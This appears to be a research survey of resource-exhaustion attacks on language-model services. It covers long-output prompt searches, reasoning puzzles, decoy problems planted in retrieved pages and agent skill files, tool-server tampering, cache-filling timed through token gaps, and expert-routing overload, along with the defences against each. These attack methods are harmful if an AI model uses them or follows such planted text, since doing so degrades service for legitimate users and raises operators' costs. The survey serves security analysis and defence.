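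ThinkTrap calls this stage offline because it comes before the actual attack, but every candidate prompt still goes to the target model, so the operator could find the whole search in its logs. In the Azure exercise, the red team searched on a copy instead.

In June and July 2025 the team tested the search on eight models through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many providers. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, an OpenAI model listed in the paper as GPT-o4, Mistral's Magistral, DeepSeek R1, Microsoft's version of R1, and three models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The team capped replies at 4,096 tokens and counted an attack as successful if the reply reached about that length. For four of the models, including Gemini and R1, a search budget of 10,000 tokens was enough. That cost about 10 cents on Gemini and 2 cents on R1. The other models needed up to 100,000 tokens, or about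 44 cents for the OpenAI model.

These budgets are small. With 10,000 tokens, an attacker can get only two replies of 4,096 tokens, or 25 of 400. Such a short search can succeed only if long replies are easy to find, which they are for reasoning models. In later tests by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 used an average of 18,136 tokens on math competition problems, more than four times ThinkTrap's cap. ThinkTrap's result is more informative for Llama 3.2, which has no separate reasoning stage.

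The prompts usually worked only on the model the team had optimised them for. When the team sent prompts optimised for a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's output to other Llama models, the replies stayed below 800 tokens. Most replies from unrelated models, such as Gemini 2.0, were also that short. The prompts worked much better on other models trained on the same DeepSeek data. An attacker who wants to move to a new target will therefore usually have to run another search on it, which its operator can observe.

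### ThinkTrap's measured loss of throughput

The paper's abstract reports that the attack can reduce a service's throughput to 1 percent of its original level. The team measured this on its own machines, since it sent only a limited number of trial queries to commercial services. The paper describes the hardware and attack rate inconsistently. The introduction mentions a server with 16 Ascend processors that received five attack prompts per minute, while the evaluation describes four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards that received ten.

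In the test on the graphics cards, the server ran a model with 8 billion parameters and an output limit of 32,768 tokens. Each attack prompt kept it computing for about four minutes. If ten prompts arrive per minute, about 40 are in progress at any time, and the number rises as the server slows down. After 80 prompts, the key-value caches had filled the busiest card's memory, and many requests failed or timed out.

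Forty long replies are a heavy load for four consumer graphics cards, but they would barely affect a large provider with thousands of accelerators. The test is therefore good evidence of a threat to a small company or university that runs its own model, and much weaker evidence of a threat to Gemini or ChatGPT.

Li and colleagues also tested lower output limits on this server. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it performed almost as badly as with no limit, and with 256 it slowed down considerably. Only a limit of 128 kept it stable. They conclude that output limits are not a practical defence, since few customers would accept such short answers.

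The slowdown may mostly reflect how little capacity this server had. Ten replies per minute, each limited to 256 tokens, come to at most 43 tokens per second. Ten ordinary requests per minute with 256-token answers would have put the same load on the server, because the limit also applies to replies to attack prompts.

On a larger server with eight Ascend processors, the team tried two other defences. Software that looked for repeated phrases gave little protection, because the wording of the replies kept changing, and it slowed down every request. A scheduler that paused each request after a fixed number of tokens and sent it to the back of the queue kept the service running. However, the scheduler also delayed legitimate long answers, and the team expects that several attackers acting together could still congest the queue.

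### Engorgio prompts and the output limit

If the target is an open model, an attacker can do the whole search offline. Dong and colleagues developed Engorgio, which, like NMTSloth, uses white-box access to make the end-of-sequence token less likely, but builds a new prompt instead of altering an existing sentence. A second objective favours text to which the model assigns high probability, so that the model continues along the same lines. Producing one prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters took less than three minutes on a single H100 accelerator, and the attacker can reuse the prompt on any service that runs the same model.

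The team tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2023, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and reported outputs 2 to 13 times as long as normal. The last column below shows the output limit divided by the normal length, which is the largest factor any attack could have reached. All lengths are averages in tokens and include the short prompt.

| Model | Limit | Normal length | Length with Engorgio | Factor | Largest possible factor |
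|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samantha | 1,024 | 232 | 944 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Samantha | 4,096 | 314 | 3,952 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Vicuna | 1,024 | 313 | 789 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| LLaMA, 30 billion parameters | 2,048 | 622 | 2,019 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 1,024 | 819 | 1,024 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The largest reported increase in reply length was for Samantha under the highest limit. Under the lower limit, the same model's replies grew by a factor of only about 4, although the attack came almost as close to the maximum. The attack succeeded every time on Llama 2 but increased the length by only a quarter, because this model normally wrote until it was near the limit. The share of replies that reach the limit is a better measure of the method itself. It was 95 percent for Samantha under the higher limit and 60 percent for Vicuna.

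The results also depend on temperature. When the team raised it from 0.1 to 0.7, Samantha's average output length under the lower limit fell from 944 to 406 tokens, because one unexpected word can make the output diverge from what the attacker calculated. In the ThinkTrap tests, however, DeepSeek R1 wrote more at higher temperatures. Many APIs let customers choose the temperature, so an attacker can often pick the value that works best.

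A company may have trained an open model further on its own data, leaving the attacker with only the original model to develop prompts on. Dong and colleagues found that such prompts still made the company's model produce outputs roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times the normal length. In their two examples, prompts developed on LLaMA made Koala's outputs 1.4 times as long, and prompts developed on Llama 2 made Orca's 2.25 times as long. Koala's outputs grew more, to 2.8 times the normal length, with prompts developed on Vicuna, another further-trained version of LLaMA.

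The team then rented machines from Hugging Face and attacked its own service. With one attacker among ten clients, or five among a hundred, the other clients' requests waited much longer in the queue but took about the same time to process.

### ReasoningBomb's plain-language puzzles

Engorgio prompts look like nonsense, which may make them easier to recognise. Liu and colleagues instead trained a language model to write short puzzles in plain language that make other models reason for a long time. Scoring each puzzle by waiting for a model's full reply would have been slow. On their server, seven increasingly effective puzzles took from 23 to 191 seconds each. They therefore trained a small program to predict the reply's length from an open model's internal state just after it had read the puzzle. Each prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds. The predictions were imperfect (their correlation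 with the actual lengths was about 0.56 on new puzzles), but they were good enough to guide the training.

The finished puzzles led ten models to produce an average of 18,759 tokens. The paper describes this as 6 to 7 times as many as benign queries, but the factor depends greatly on which queries count as benign:

| Ordinary input for comparison | Average tokens | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 1,158 | 16.2 |
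| Short reasoning questions | 4,268 | 4.4 |
| Mean of these two sets | 2,713 | 6.9 |
| Competition mathematics | 11,926 | 1.6 |
| Puzzles by the same model before its special training | 12,201 | 1.5 |

Each puzzle would add a large load to a service that mostly answers factual questions, but on a mathematics service it would take only a little more work than a difficult problem from a student. Most of the effect comes from giving a reasoning model a hard problem, and the special training increases it by about half.

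The paper also reports an "amplification ratio" of 286.7, which is the number of generated tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens. Unlike an amplification factor, this ratio does not compare against ordinary requests. Competition problems have a ratio of 97.

Individual models reacted very differently:

| Model | Short reasoning questions | Competition mathematics | ReasoningBomb |
|---|---|---|---|
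| GPT-5 | 1,505 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Claude 4.5 | 4,253 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| Gemini 3 | 2,411 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6,407 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1,266 | 3,738 | 4,148 |

DeepSeek V3, which has no separate reasoning step, wrote only 11 percent more for the puzzles than for competition mathematics. GPT-5 used about three times as many tokens for the puzzles as for mathematics, but still far fewer than Claude or Gemini. An older method, which uses prompts of more than 5,000 tokens, was more effective than ReasoningBomb on Claude 4.5, making it write 32,285 tokens.

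Liu and colleagues also simulated a server on which 10 percent of the requests were attack puzzles and the rest were short factual questions. If a fraction p of requests each take a times as long as the others, they use a share

s = pa / (pa + 1 − p)

of the computing time. Solving for a gives a = s(1 − p) / (p(1 − s)), so the reported shares reveal how much longer the average puzzle took than an ordinary question:

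| Output limit | Computing time used by puzzles | Time per puzzle relative to an ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 27.4% | 3.4× |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | 6.8× |
| 16,000 tokens | 57.2% | 12.0× |
| 32,000 tokens | 64.3% | 16.2× |

Lowering the limit from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens removes about four fifths of the attack's leverage. Under attack, the simulated server went from completing 8.5 ordinary requests per minute to 4.3 at the higher limit, and from 9.7 to 6.9 at the lower one. It handled one request at a time, whereas real services run many together in a batch. The team argues that low limits would also cut off legitimate reasoning, and its figures support this, since competition problems took almost 12,000 tokens on average.

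### Extra reasoning from a retrieved document

Attackers can place adversarial text in documents that a model retrieves, instead of sending the prompt themselves. Many chatbots and coding assistants retrieve web pages or program files before they answer, and Kumar and colleagues placed a decoy problem in this material. When a user asks an ordinary question, the application retrieves the altered page, and the model works through the decoy before it answers correctly. The attacker can test the decoy on a proxy model without ever contacting the target service. In the service's logs, the request that uses the extra computation comes from a legitimate user, who may notice only that the answer was slow.

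In one example, a user asks what year the first human landed on Mars. The model normally used 384 tokens to explain that nobody has. With a decoy in the retrieved encyclopedia article, it used 10,624 tokens, almost 28 times as many, and gave essentially the same answer. With a decoy written to fit the article's subject, which would be harder to filter out, it used 5,888.

The team reports increases of 13-fold and 46-fold on two sets of factual questions, and of up to 12-fold on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The decoy may add roughly the same amount of work whatever the user asks. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o1 went from about 920 tokens to 13,500, a factor of 14.6, and GPT-5 went from 560 to about 15,500, a factor of 27.7. The totals are similar, and the factors differ mainly because GPT-5 normally used fewer tokens. If a decoy adds D tokens to a request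 that normally takes n, the factor is 1 + D/n. With a decoy that adds 13,000 tokens, the factor is 27 for a 500-token request but only 3.6 for a 5,000-token request.

Three reasoning models used an average of 8,923 tokens on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but 21,080 on a kind of puzzle that people find much simpler. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model continues longest when it can check each small step and go back after a mistake, and is less likely to try again when it cannot tell whether a step is right.

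Coding agents were vulnerable too. The team hid decoys in program code, project README files, and skill files, which tell an agent how to carry out a type of task. The paper's abstract gives a maximum increase of 17-fold for these tests, while its introduction gives 12.7-fold for skill files. Decoys in pictures had much less effect, at most 2.7-fold. *CODE* (2026) extends the approach by poisoning the collection of documents from which an application retrieves material.

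An output limit also gives less protection when a model runs as an agent, because the limit usually applies to each reply and a task can take many replies. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes the text of a tool server, a program that an agent calls for information or actions, so that the agent calls the tool repeatedly and writes a long message each time. With a limit of 16,384 tokens per reply, five replies can total almost 82,000, and Llama 3.3 used 81,830 on average for tasks that normally took 260. It still completed 96 percent of them, compared with 98 percent without the attack. Across the six models, the increase ranged from 65-fold to 658-fold. The largest was on Mistral Large, from 87 tokens to 57,255, and owes much to the very small baseline. All the tests ran in a simulator, so they do not show how a commercial agent with a limit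 on the whole task would behave.

### Comparing attacks on equal terms

Tests by an attack's own inventors don't reliably show which attack is strongest. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb on o1, it increased reasoning by less than 20 percent. When Liu and colleagues tried OverThink on their ten models, it produced fewer than 8,000 tokens on average, less than half as many as their own ReasoningBomb puzzles. Each team designed its test for its own purpose. Kumar's team put the attack text in a retrieved document, while Liu's team put it in the user's prompt. Gu and colleagues note in their survey that papers in this field also use different measures, including tokens, milliseconds and energy, which makes many results impossible to compare.

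Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, offer a benchmark in which different attackers face the same model with the same settings. They compare two black-box methods. One is an evolutionary search for short sequences of English words, and the other is a small neural network that learns by trial and error to write openings that lead to long texts. The main measure is the Over-Generation Factor:

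OGF = generated tokens / context window

On Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, the evolutionary search averaged an OGF of 1.39 and reached at least 2 in 25 percent of trials. The neural network averaged 2.70 and reached at least 2 in 64 percent. In 46 percent of the neural network's trials, Phi-3 was still generating text when it used up the token budget.

OGF does not depend on a choice of ordinary prompts, so it avoids the baseline problem that affects the ReasoningBomb figures. It works well for ranking attackers on a single model but is less suitable for comparing models, because their context windows differ so much. An output of 10,800 tokens gives an OGF of 2.7 on a model with a 4,000-token window, but 0.08 on one with a 128,000-token window. A service that stops when the context window is full can never have an OGF above 1. The Phi-3 results therefore describe software that lets a model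 continue past its window, which a commercial service may well not allow.

### Older and newer models

Some attacks that worked on older models do not work on newer ones. On the ten models in the ReasoningBomb study, Engorgio prompts produced only 282 to 731 tokens on average, depending on the model, which was fewer than short factual questions produced. The prompts were made without white-box access to these models, so this was a test of transfer, and new prompts made for the open models among them might do better. Dong and colleagues had earlier found that LLMEffiChecker, the successor to NMTSloth, had little effect on most of the chat models they tested. It makes small changes to spelling and wording, and it probably had little effect because newer models cope better with typing errors.

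Newer models can write much more than early ones. Li and colleagues failed to attack several early models, such as Llama 2, and attribute this to the models' inability to produce long answers. Kumar and colleagues report that newer reasoning models use up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens as earlier ones.

The most recent commercial models in these tests are Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, all released in 2025. Their developers have since released newer ones. The OverThink paper quotes prices for GPT-5.5 Pro but lists no GPT model later than GPT-5 in its experiments. The results do not reliably predict how later models will behave, because a newer model does not necessarily write more. GPT-5 used less than a third as many tokens on the ReasoningBomb puzzles as DeepSeek R1, which came out months earlier.

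## Requests that block the scheduler and memory other users share

Long answers use a lot of computation, but Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that modern language-model servers protect other users from the resulting delays fairly well until memory runs out. Their attack, Fill and Squeeze, therefore targets the memory and the scheduler that manages it.

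### Continuous batching and the key-value cache

The simplest way to process requests together is to run a batch until its last answer finishes, so one long answer delays all the other requests. Modern servers instead use continuous batching, which removes finished requests and adds new ones after every decode step. A new request then waits for only one step, as Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*.

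Under continuous batching, a slow request occupies only one of many places, whereas the queue formula in the first section assumed that it blocks every request behind it. Wang and colleagues estimate that on a server with 16 places and spare memory, a long request typically adds less than 7 milliseconds to another user's wait.

Memory is the tighter limit. The key-value cache saves the model from recomputing earlier tokens at each step, but it takes up a lot of space. For one model with 13 billion parameters, Kwon and colleagues calculate the cache for each token as

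2 × 5,120 × 40 × 2 bytes ≈ 800 kilobytes

because the model stores two lists (the keys and the values) of 5,120 numbers in each of its 40 layers, at 2 bytes per number. A text of 2,048 tokens needs about 1.6 gigabytes. On an accelerator with 40 gigabytes, the model's weights take up about 65 percent of the memory and the caches can use close to 30 percent. That is room for roughly 15,000 tokens, or seven texts of that length.

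Older servers reserved space for the longest possible answer, and as little as 20 percent of the cache memory held useful data. Kwon and colleagues built vLLM, an open-source server that divides this memory into small blocks and assigns them as each text grows. This means the server can run more requests, but it admits each one without knowing how much memory it will need, so it can accept more work than fits, like the placement model in the Azure exercise.

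When the memory is full, the server preempts a running request, pausing it and taking back its memory. The server can copy the request's cache to the computer's ordinary memory and back again later, or delete the cache and recompute it. *Stream2LLM* (2026), a system for shortening the wait before an answer begins, compares the time for recomputation with the time for both transfers. The current version of vLLM recomputes the cache, and its *Optimization and Tuning* guide warns that preemption can reduce performance.

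Users experience these problems as two kinds of delay. The time to first token is the wait between sending a request and seeing the answer begin, including queueing and prefill. The time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that. A full cache can increase both.

### How four long requests can delay six short ones

Suppose a server has room for 10,000 cached tokens and performs 20 decode steps per second. Four long requests hold 2,400 tokens each, leaving 400 free, and each will stop at 3,000. Six new requests arrive. The first in the queue has a 500-token prompt, and the five behind it have 60-token prompts.

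The 500-token prompt does not fit in the free memory. The five small ones would, but this server admits requests strictly in order of arrival, so all six wait. The memory shortage causes this head-of-line blocking even though the processor could take on more work.

The four long requests together grow by 80 tokens per second and use up the free space in five seconds. The server then preempts the newest request, freeing 2,500 tokens, and puts it at the front of the queue, as vLLM does. The other three keep growing, so the free space immediately drops below the 2,500 tokens that the preempted request needs to resume. This blocks it and every request behind it. After another 25 seconds the three requests finish, and the server can admit the rest.

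The six new users have waited about 30 seconds for a first token that would normally appear almost immediately. If the server had room for 20,000 tokens, the same four long requests would not have made them queue.

### How Fill and Squeeze works

The attack deliberately creates and prolongs this situation. In the "fill" stage, requests with long answers use up the cache until the server stops admitting new requests. In the "squeeze" stage, smaller requests keep the memory near its limit, so the server repeatedly preempts and restores requests. The attacker pauses when the server is likely to preempt the attacker's own requests.

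The attacker is an ordinary customer who cannot see the model's internals or how full the cache is. The attacker can still estimate memory use from the gaps between tokens in a streamed answer, because each decode step takes longer as the cache fills and the accelerator has to read more data. To calibrate the estimate, the attacker runs a separate server with the same model and type of accelerator. Wang and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but the attacker still has to know or guess what the service runs on.

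They tested Fill and Squeeze on vLLM with three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, mostly on a single Nvidia L40S accelerator with 48 gigabytes of memory. They compared it with three attacks that lengthen answers without tracking the server's memory: Engorgio, described in the previous section; LoopLLM, which makes a model repeat itself; and ExtendAttack, which adds decoding tasks to a question. The table gives the average time to first token for ordinary users, in seconds. Fill and Squeeze appears twice because it can use different kinds of prompts.

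| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain-text prompts | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

An early version of the paper reports that Fill and Squeeze slows the time to first token by 20 to 280 times compared with existing attacks. Compared with normal service, plain-text prompts made the wait about 75 times as long on Qwen and 742 times as long on Gemma. Compared with the strongest of the three older attacks on each model, the better version of Fill and Squeeze made the wait about 20 times as long on Qwen, 10 times as long on Gemma and only 1.2 times as long on DeepSeek.

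### Whether long answers are harmless by themselves

The table only partly supports the team's claim that longer outputs do little harm under continuous batching. Engorgio had almost no effect on the time to first token, but ExtendAttack raised it to more than ten seconds on two models. Engorgio never forced a preemption, while the other two older attacks forced between 89 and 3,414 per run. When there were enough long answers to fill the cache, they delayed other users.

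Engorgio may also be a poor test of the claim. On Qwen, each Engorgio request cost the attacker about a tenth as much as a LoopLLM request. The price depends on the number of tokens, so Engorgio's answers were probably much shorter. Liu and colleagues had also found that Engorgio's prompts produced short answers on newer models.

The results also depend on the server. SGLang, another open-source server, reserves space for up to 4,096 future tokens when it admits a request, so a few requests with long expected answers can block the queue before memory is full. On SGLang with Gemma, Engorgio raised the average time to first token to 201 seconds, Fill and Squeeze to 212, and LoopLLM to 267. With Qwen, Engorgio again had no effect.

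Tracking the memory made a difference on vLLM. In a separate test with Qwen, the full attack caused an average wait of 12.1 seconds. Sending only long requests caused an average wait of 3.6 seconds, although it led to three times as many preemptions. Sending only short requests had no effect because they never filled the cache.

The attack also needed fewer requests. Its most effective version used 73 on Qwen, whereas Engorgio used 4,613. At commercial token prices, Fill and Squeeze cost $0.42 to $0.75 per run on Qwen, compared with $0.80 to $1.18 for the older attacks. On DeepSeek it cost $0.86 to $0.95, more than ExtendAttack's $0.85. These amounts exclude the cost of the surrogate server that the attacker needs for calibration.

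### Defences that protect the queue or the memory

A scheduler could skip a request that doesn't fit and admit smaller ones behind it. In the invented example, the five short questions could start immediately. But they and the four long requests would fill the remaining memory in about half a second, and the server would have to start preempting requests. Users would see their answers begin quickly and then stall. Wang and colleagues similarly expect skipping ahead to remove most of the delay before the first token but not the slowdown between tokens.

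Fair scheduling is another option. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) proposes that the server count the service each client has received, update the count with every new token, and serve the client with the lowest count next. When a client returns after a quiet period, the server raises that client's count so that the client can't save up unused turns. This method works with continuous batching and doesn't require the server to predict an answer's length. However, according to *Equinox* (2025), equal numbers of tokens can use very different amounts of resources. Fair scheduling also can't free memory held by requests that are already running.

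Limiting how much cache one customer can hold directly protects the shared memory, provided the operator can tell when several accounts belong to the same customer. Limiting answer length also helps. The attack did not change the time to first token with Llama 3.1, which the team attributes to a strict length limit and the model's tendency to stop early. But these limits affect people who need long documents or answers.

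The server could preempt the request that holds the most memory instead of the newest one. The attacker's long requests would then be more likely to be preempted, but so would legitimate long requests. An operator could also send tokens in groups to hide the gaps that reveal how full the cache is. The attack would still be possible without this feedback, but less efficient. The team discusses these changes but did not test them.

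### RepetitionCurse and overloaded experts

An attacker can also create a bottleneck during prefill, before the model writes anything. A mixture-of-experts model has sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Large services often spread these experts over different accelerators. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that highly repetitive prompts make the router choose the same few experts for nearly every token. The accelerators holding those experts become overloaded, and the others have to wait for them at every layer.

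The team derived a limit on the imbalance. If there are D accelerators with E experts each, and the router picks k experts per token, the busiest accelerator can receive at most

D × min(k, E) / k

times its fair share of the work. Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts and uses two per token. On eight accelerators with one expert each, the limit is 8 × 1 / 2 = 4. Two accelerators then do half of the expert work each, instead of an eighth.

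In tests on the team's servers, the time to first token for Mixtral on eight accelerators rose 1.61-fold when half the requests were hostile and 2.48-fold when all were. The increase stayed below the limit partly because the attack does not slow other work, such as attention.

The effect depends on the attacker's share of the traffic. If a fraction a of the tokens in a batch comes from the attacker, the busiest accelerator in this setup gets at most 1 + 3a times its normal load. That limit is 2.5 times the normal load when half the tokens are the attacker's and 1.3 times when a tenth are. Disrupting a busy service this way would take a lot of traffic, whereas the Fill and Squeeze test used only 73 requests.

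Models with many small experts resisted hostile requests better. When half of the requests were hostile, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, slowed by 12 percent on eight accelerators and by 53 percent on 32.

Moving experts between accelerators helps only in some cases. One existing program periodically rearranges them based on recent traffic. Even when that traffic included the attack, the program lowered the team's bottleneck score for Mixtral on four accelerators only from 0.56 to 0.54. Llama 4 Scout uses one expert per token, so no arrangement can divide the work if every token goes to the same expert.

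Huang and colleagues also considered a filter that uses a second language model to recognise very predictable text. They rejected it because it would slow every request and might block program code, which is also predictable. They did not test a simple count of how often each token occurs, which would need no second model.

### Whose delay the studies measured

The best-known figure for RepetitionCurse is a 3.06-fold increase in latency on Mixtral-8x7B, which is the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval. The team sent 100 repetitive and 100 normal prompts of 20,000 tokens each to a commercial API and timed its own requests. The repetitive prompts took an average of 25.8 seconds to produce a first token, compared with 5.3 seconds for the normal ones, a 4.9-fold increase.

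Huang and colleagues could not tell whether other customers waited longer, because they kept the request rate low to avoid disrupting the service and could not observe anyone else's requests. The cause of the delay is also uncertain. The measured slowdown was 4.9-fold, but by the team's own formula, uneven routing should slow Mixtral by at most 4-fold. Kimi-Linear slowed at least 4.7-fold on a commercial API, but no more than 1.67-fold on the team's servers, even when every request was hostile. Uneven routing may have contributed, but something else probably did too.

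An attacker's own waiting time can overstate the harm, because under continuous batching a request may take minutes without delaying other requests. It can also understate the harm, as in the squeeze stage of Fill and Squeeze, where the attacker's requests are fairly short and the delay falls mainly on people whose requests lose their place or cannot start. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how long ordinary users wait.

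Average waiting time can hide how unevenly delays are spread across users. When Fill and Squeeze used plain-text prompts on Qwen, ordinary users waited 11 seconds on average, but the 99th-percentile wait (P99) was 400 seconds. The slowest 1 percent of requests therefore accounted for more than a third of all waiting time. On Gemma, the average was 98 seconds and the P99 was 168, so the delay affected far more users. Measuring only the wait for the first token can also miss a slowdown. Engorgio left that wait unchanged on Qwen but increased the time per output token by 39 percent.

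Huang and colleagues estimated what RepetitionCurse would do to a service that normally answers 99 percent of requests within a promised time. They assumed that response times follow a log-normal distribution, in which most requests are fast and a few are very slow. If every response takes r times as long, the share that still meets the promise is

Φ(2.326 − ln r / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ describes how widely response times vary. With r = 2.48 and σ = 0.74, a value they took from real traffic, the share falls to 86.4 percent. But 2.48 is the slowdown in batches made up entirely of attack prompts, which contain no ordinary users. With the figure for mixed batches, 1.61, the formula gives about 95 percent. People queueing behind the attack batches would also wait longer, which this calculation leaves out.

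### From one test server to a commercial service

The Fill and Squeeze results apply most directly to an organisation that runs vLLM with its default settings on one or two accelerators. The attack relies on all customers sharing one pool of cache memory without individual quotas, and on the scheduler admitting requests in order of arrival. A commercial provider may have changed any of these conditions.

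More hardware also makes the attack harder. Wang and colleagues kept the attack's strength constant and spread the model over more accelerators, which enlarged the shared cache. The delay was considerably shorter with four accelerators than with two, and eight neutralised the attack. With RepetitionCurse, however, spreading one model's experts over more accelerators makes the imbalance worse, though adding complete copies of the model, known as replicas, does not.

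Large services use a load balancer to spread incoming requests across many replicas. If the server in the invented example normally had 6,000 tokens free, an attacker would have to fill 600,000 tokens to block a hundred replicas like it. Quotas would force the attacker to spread this work over many accounts. Giving each group of customers its own queue would confine the delay to one group, as long as the groups did not share cache memory.

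Some load balancers keep sending a customer's requests to the same replica. An attacker could then target that replica with far fewer requests, but would affect only the customers who share it. In a test based on real traffic patterns, attacking at busy times cost about 40 percent less, because ordinary requests had already used part of the memory.

Wang and colleagues collected evidence from a commercial deployment for only the timing signal. With an industry partner, they observed a service running a much larger Qwen model on two replicas, each with eight accelerators. After training on data from each setup, their estimator sorted cache use into the correct range 87 percent of the time on the test server and 77 percent on a single production replica. Accuracy fell to 68 percent when they applied the production version, without retraining, to traffic spread over both replicas.

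An attacker could therefore still learn something about memory use on such a service. The team did not attack it, so they did not measure how long its customers would have waited. Cache use never exceeded 63 percent in the traffic they recorded, so an attacker would have had to fill more than a third of the cache before any request had to wait for memory.

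## Whether such attacks work and occur outside experiments

Researchers and red teams produced the slowdowns described in the previous sections. Companies explaining recent large outages of cloud and AI services have blamed traffic floods, configuration errors and failed infrastructure. Attackers may rarely use crafted inputs, or companies may not recognise or report such attacks.

### Recorded outages

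In July 2024, a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, a flood of traffic from many sources, disrupted Azure and Microsoft 365. According to ThreatDown's *Azure outage was DDoS attack made worse by failed mitigation*, the flood activated Microsoft's DDoS protection, but its initial investigation suggested that an error in that protection amplified the damage. Engineers first rerouted traffic, which did not fully restore the service, then introduced a revised fix region by region. Microsoft's explanation involved network traffic, not a model's computation.

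The Azure outage of February 2026 happened without an attacker. Singal (2026), in *Azure outage disrupts VMs and identity services for over 10 hours*, reports that Microsoft unintentionally applied a policy change to some of its own storage accounts. The change blocked access to software that virtual machines download when they start, so customers in several regions could not start new ones. Microsoft deployed a fix within about two hours, but the fix caused a spike in traffic that overwhelmed the service that programs use to prove their identity to Azure. Several attempts to add capacity failed because of the backlog and the volume of repeated requests. Microsoft finally cut off all traffic to the service so that it could be repaired without load.

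On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed within about an hour and a half of each other. The times and causes below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

| Company | Errors began (UTC) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | about 13:23 | An "infrastructure issue" |
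| SpaceXAI (Grok) | 13:30 | Outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT, Codex) | about 14:43 | Routing error |

Some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but CircleID found no acknowledgement from Google. The Claude and Grok outages may be connected. SpaceXAI apologized to companies that use its hardware (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*), and Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre (ITPro, *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*). ITPro also mentions a theory among users that people who could not reach Grok or Claude moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. When Xinhua reported on the outages the next day, no public information confirmed a common cause.

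None of these explanations mentions crafted inputs, but some rule them out more firmly than others. A policy change that blocks a download is specific and sufficient to explain a failure, while "infrastructure issue" could cover almost any cause, including crafted inputs.

### What MITRE's ratings mean

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the maturity labels in ATLAS. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. In July 2026, MITRE rated Denial of AI Service "Demonstrated" and Cost Harvesting "Feasible", so by these definitions it based neither rating on a real incident.

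The ratings are a poor guide to how difficult an attack is. MITRE also rates Excessive Queries "Feasible", although anyone with a simple program can send many ordinary requests. Resource-Intensive Queries has the same rating, but its entry cites *Sponge Examples*, which describes a test that slowed Microsoft's live translation service. That test arguably meets the definition of "Demonstrated".

### An independent test of attacks on object detectors

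Monteuuis and colleagues challenge the research most directly. They developed EVADE, a framework for judging whether an attack is practical, and in *Latency NMS Attacks* they applied it to attacks on non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step in which an object detector compares overlapping boxes and discards duplicates. They concluded that the attacks did not produce the claimed slowdowns, did not transfer to other models, and kept processing times within the limits of the applications they considered.

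Gu and colleagues ran the four attacks that have public code against 15 YOLO object detectors, on seven hardware platforms and with three sets of pictures. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version. Two of them use a fixed pattern that an attacker can add to any picture, and these patterns stopped working when the team switched from one set of driving scenes to another. The attacks still worked after the team converted the models to other file formats. One of them, Overload, also worked after the team reduced the model's numerical precision.

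The team based its conclusion about hardware on a calculation. They timed NMS on each platform with artificial boxes, then worked out how many boxes an attack would need to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On a graphics processor, an attack would need more boxes than the models pass to NMS, which is at most 25,000 for YOLOv5 and 8,000 for YOLOv8, regardless of the image. On an ordinary processor, an attack could still delay YOLOv5 by two seconds, while YOLOv8's lower maximum kept the delay under half a second.

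Gu and colleagues are less convinced by one of the three defences, which lowers the maximum number of detections the system reports from 300 to 10. With this limit, the system reported 6 to 8 boxes under attack, close to the normal 5. But NMS discards the surplus only after comparing all the boxes, so the limit protects the next program in the pipeline but does not reduce the work NMS does.

A time limit is also a better test for a vehicle than for a shared cloud service. The Groundswell attack from the first section increased the processing time for a picture from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. That is still far below 100 milliseconds, but a processor handling one picture at a time would process only 24 pictures per second instead of 66. On a busy service, this could cause a long queue even if each picture were processed within the time limit.

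### Transfer and newer attacks

*Overload* (2023) reported that its pictures did not transfer between models in the YOLOv5 family. Its alternative was to craft each picture on several models at once. *SlowPerception* (2024), an attack on the cameras of self-driving cars, used the same approach and reported that latency rose about 200-fold on several detectors. The slowdown on YOLOv5 was 19 percent lower than when the attackers optimised for that model alone. The 200-fold figure appears to concern detectors in the set used for crafting. If so, it is evidence that one picture can work on several known models, but it provides little evidence about unknown ones.

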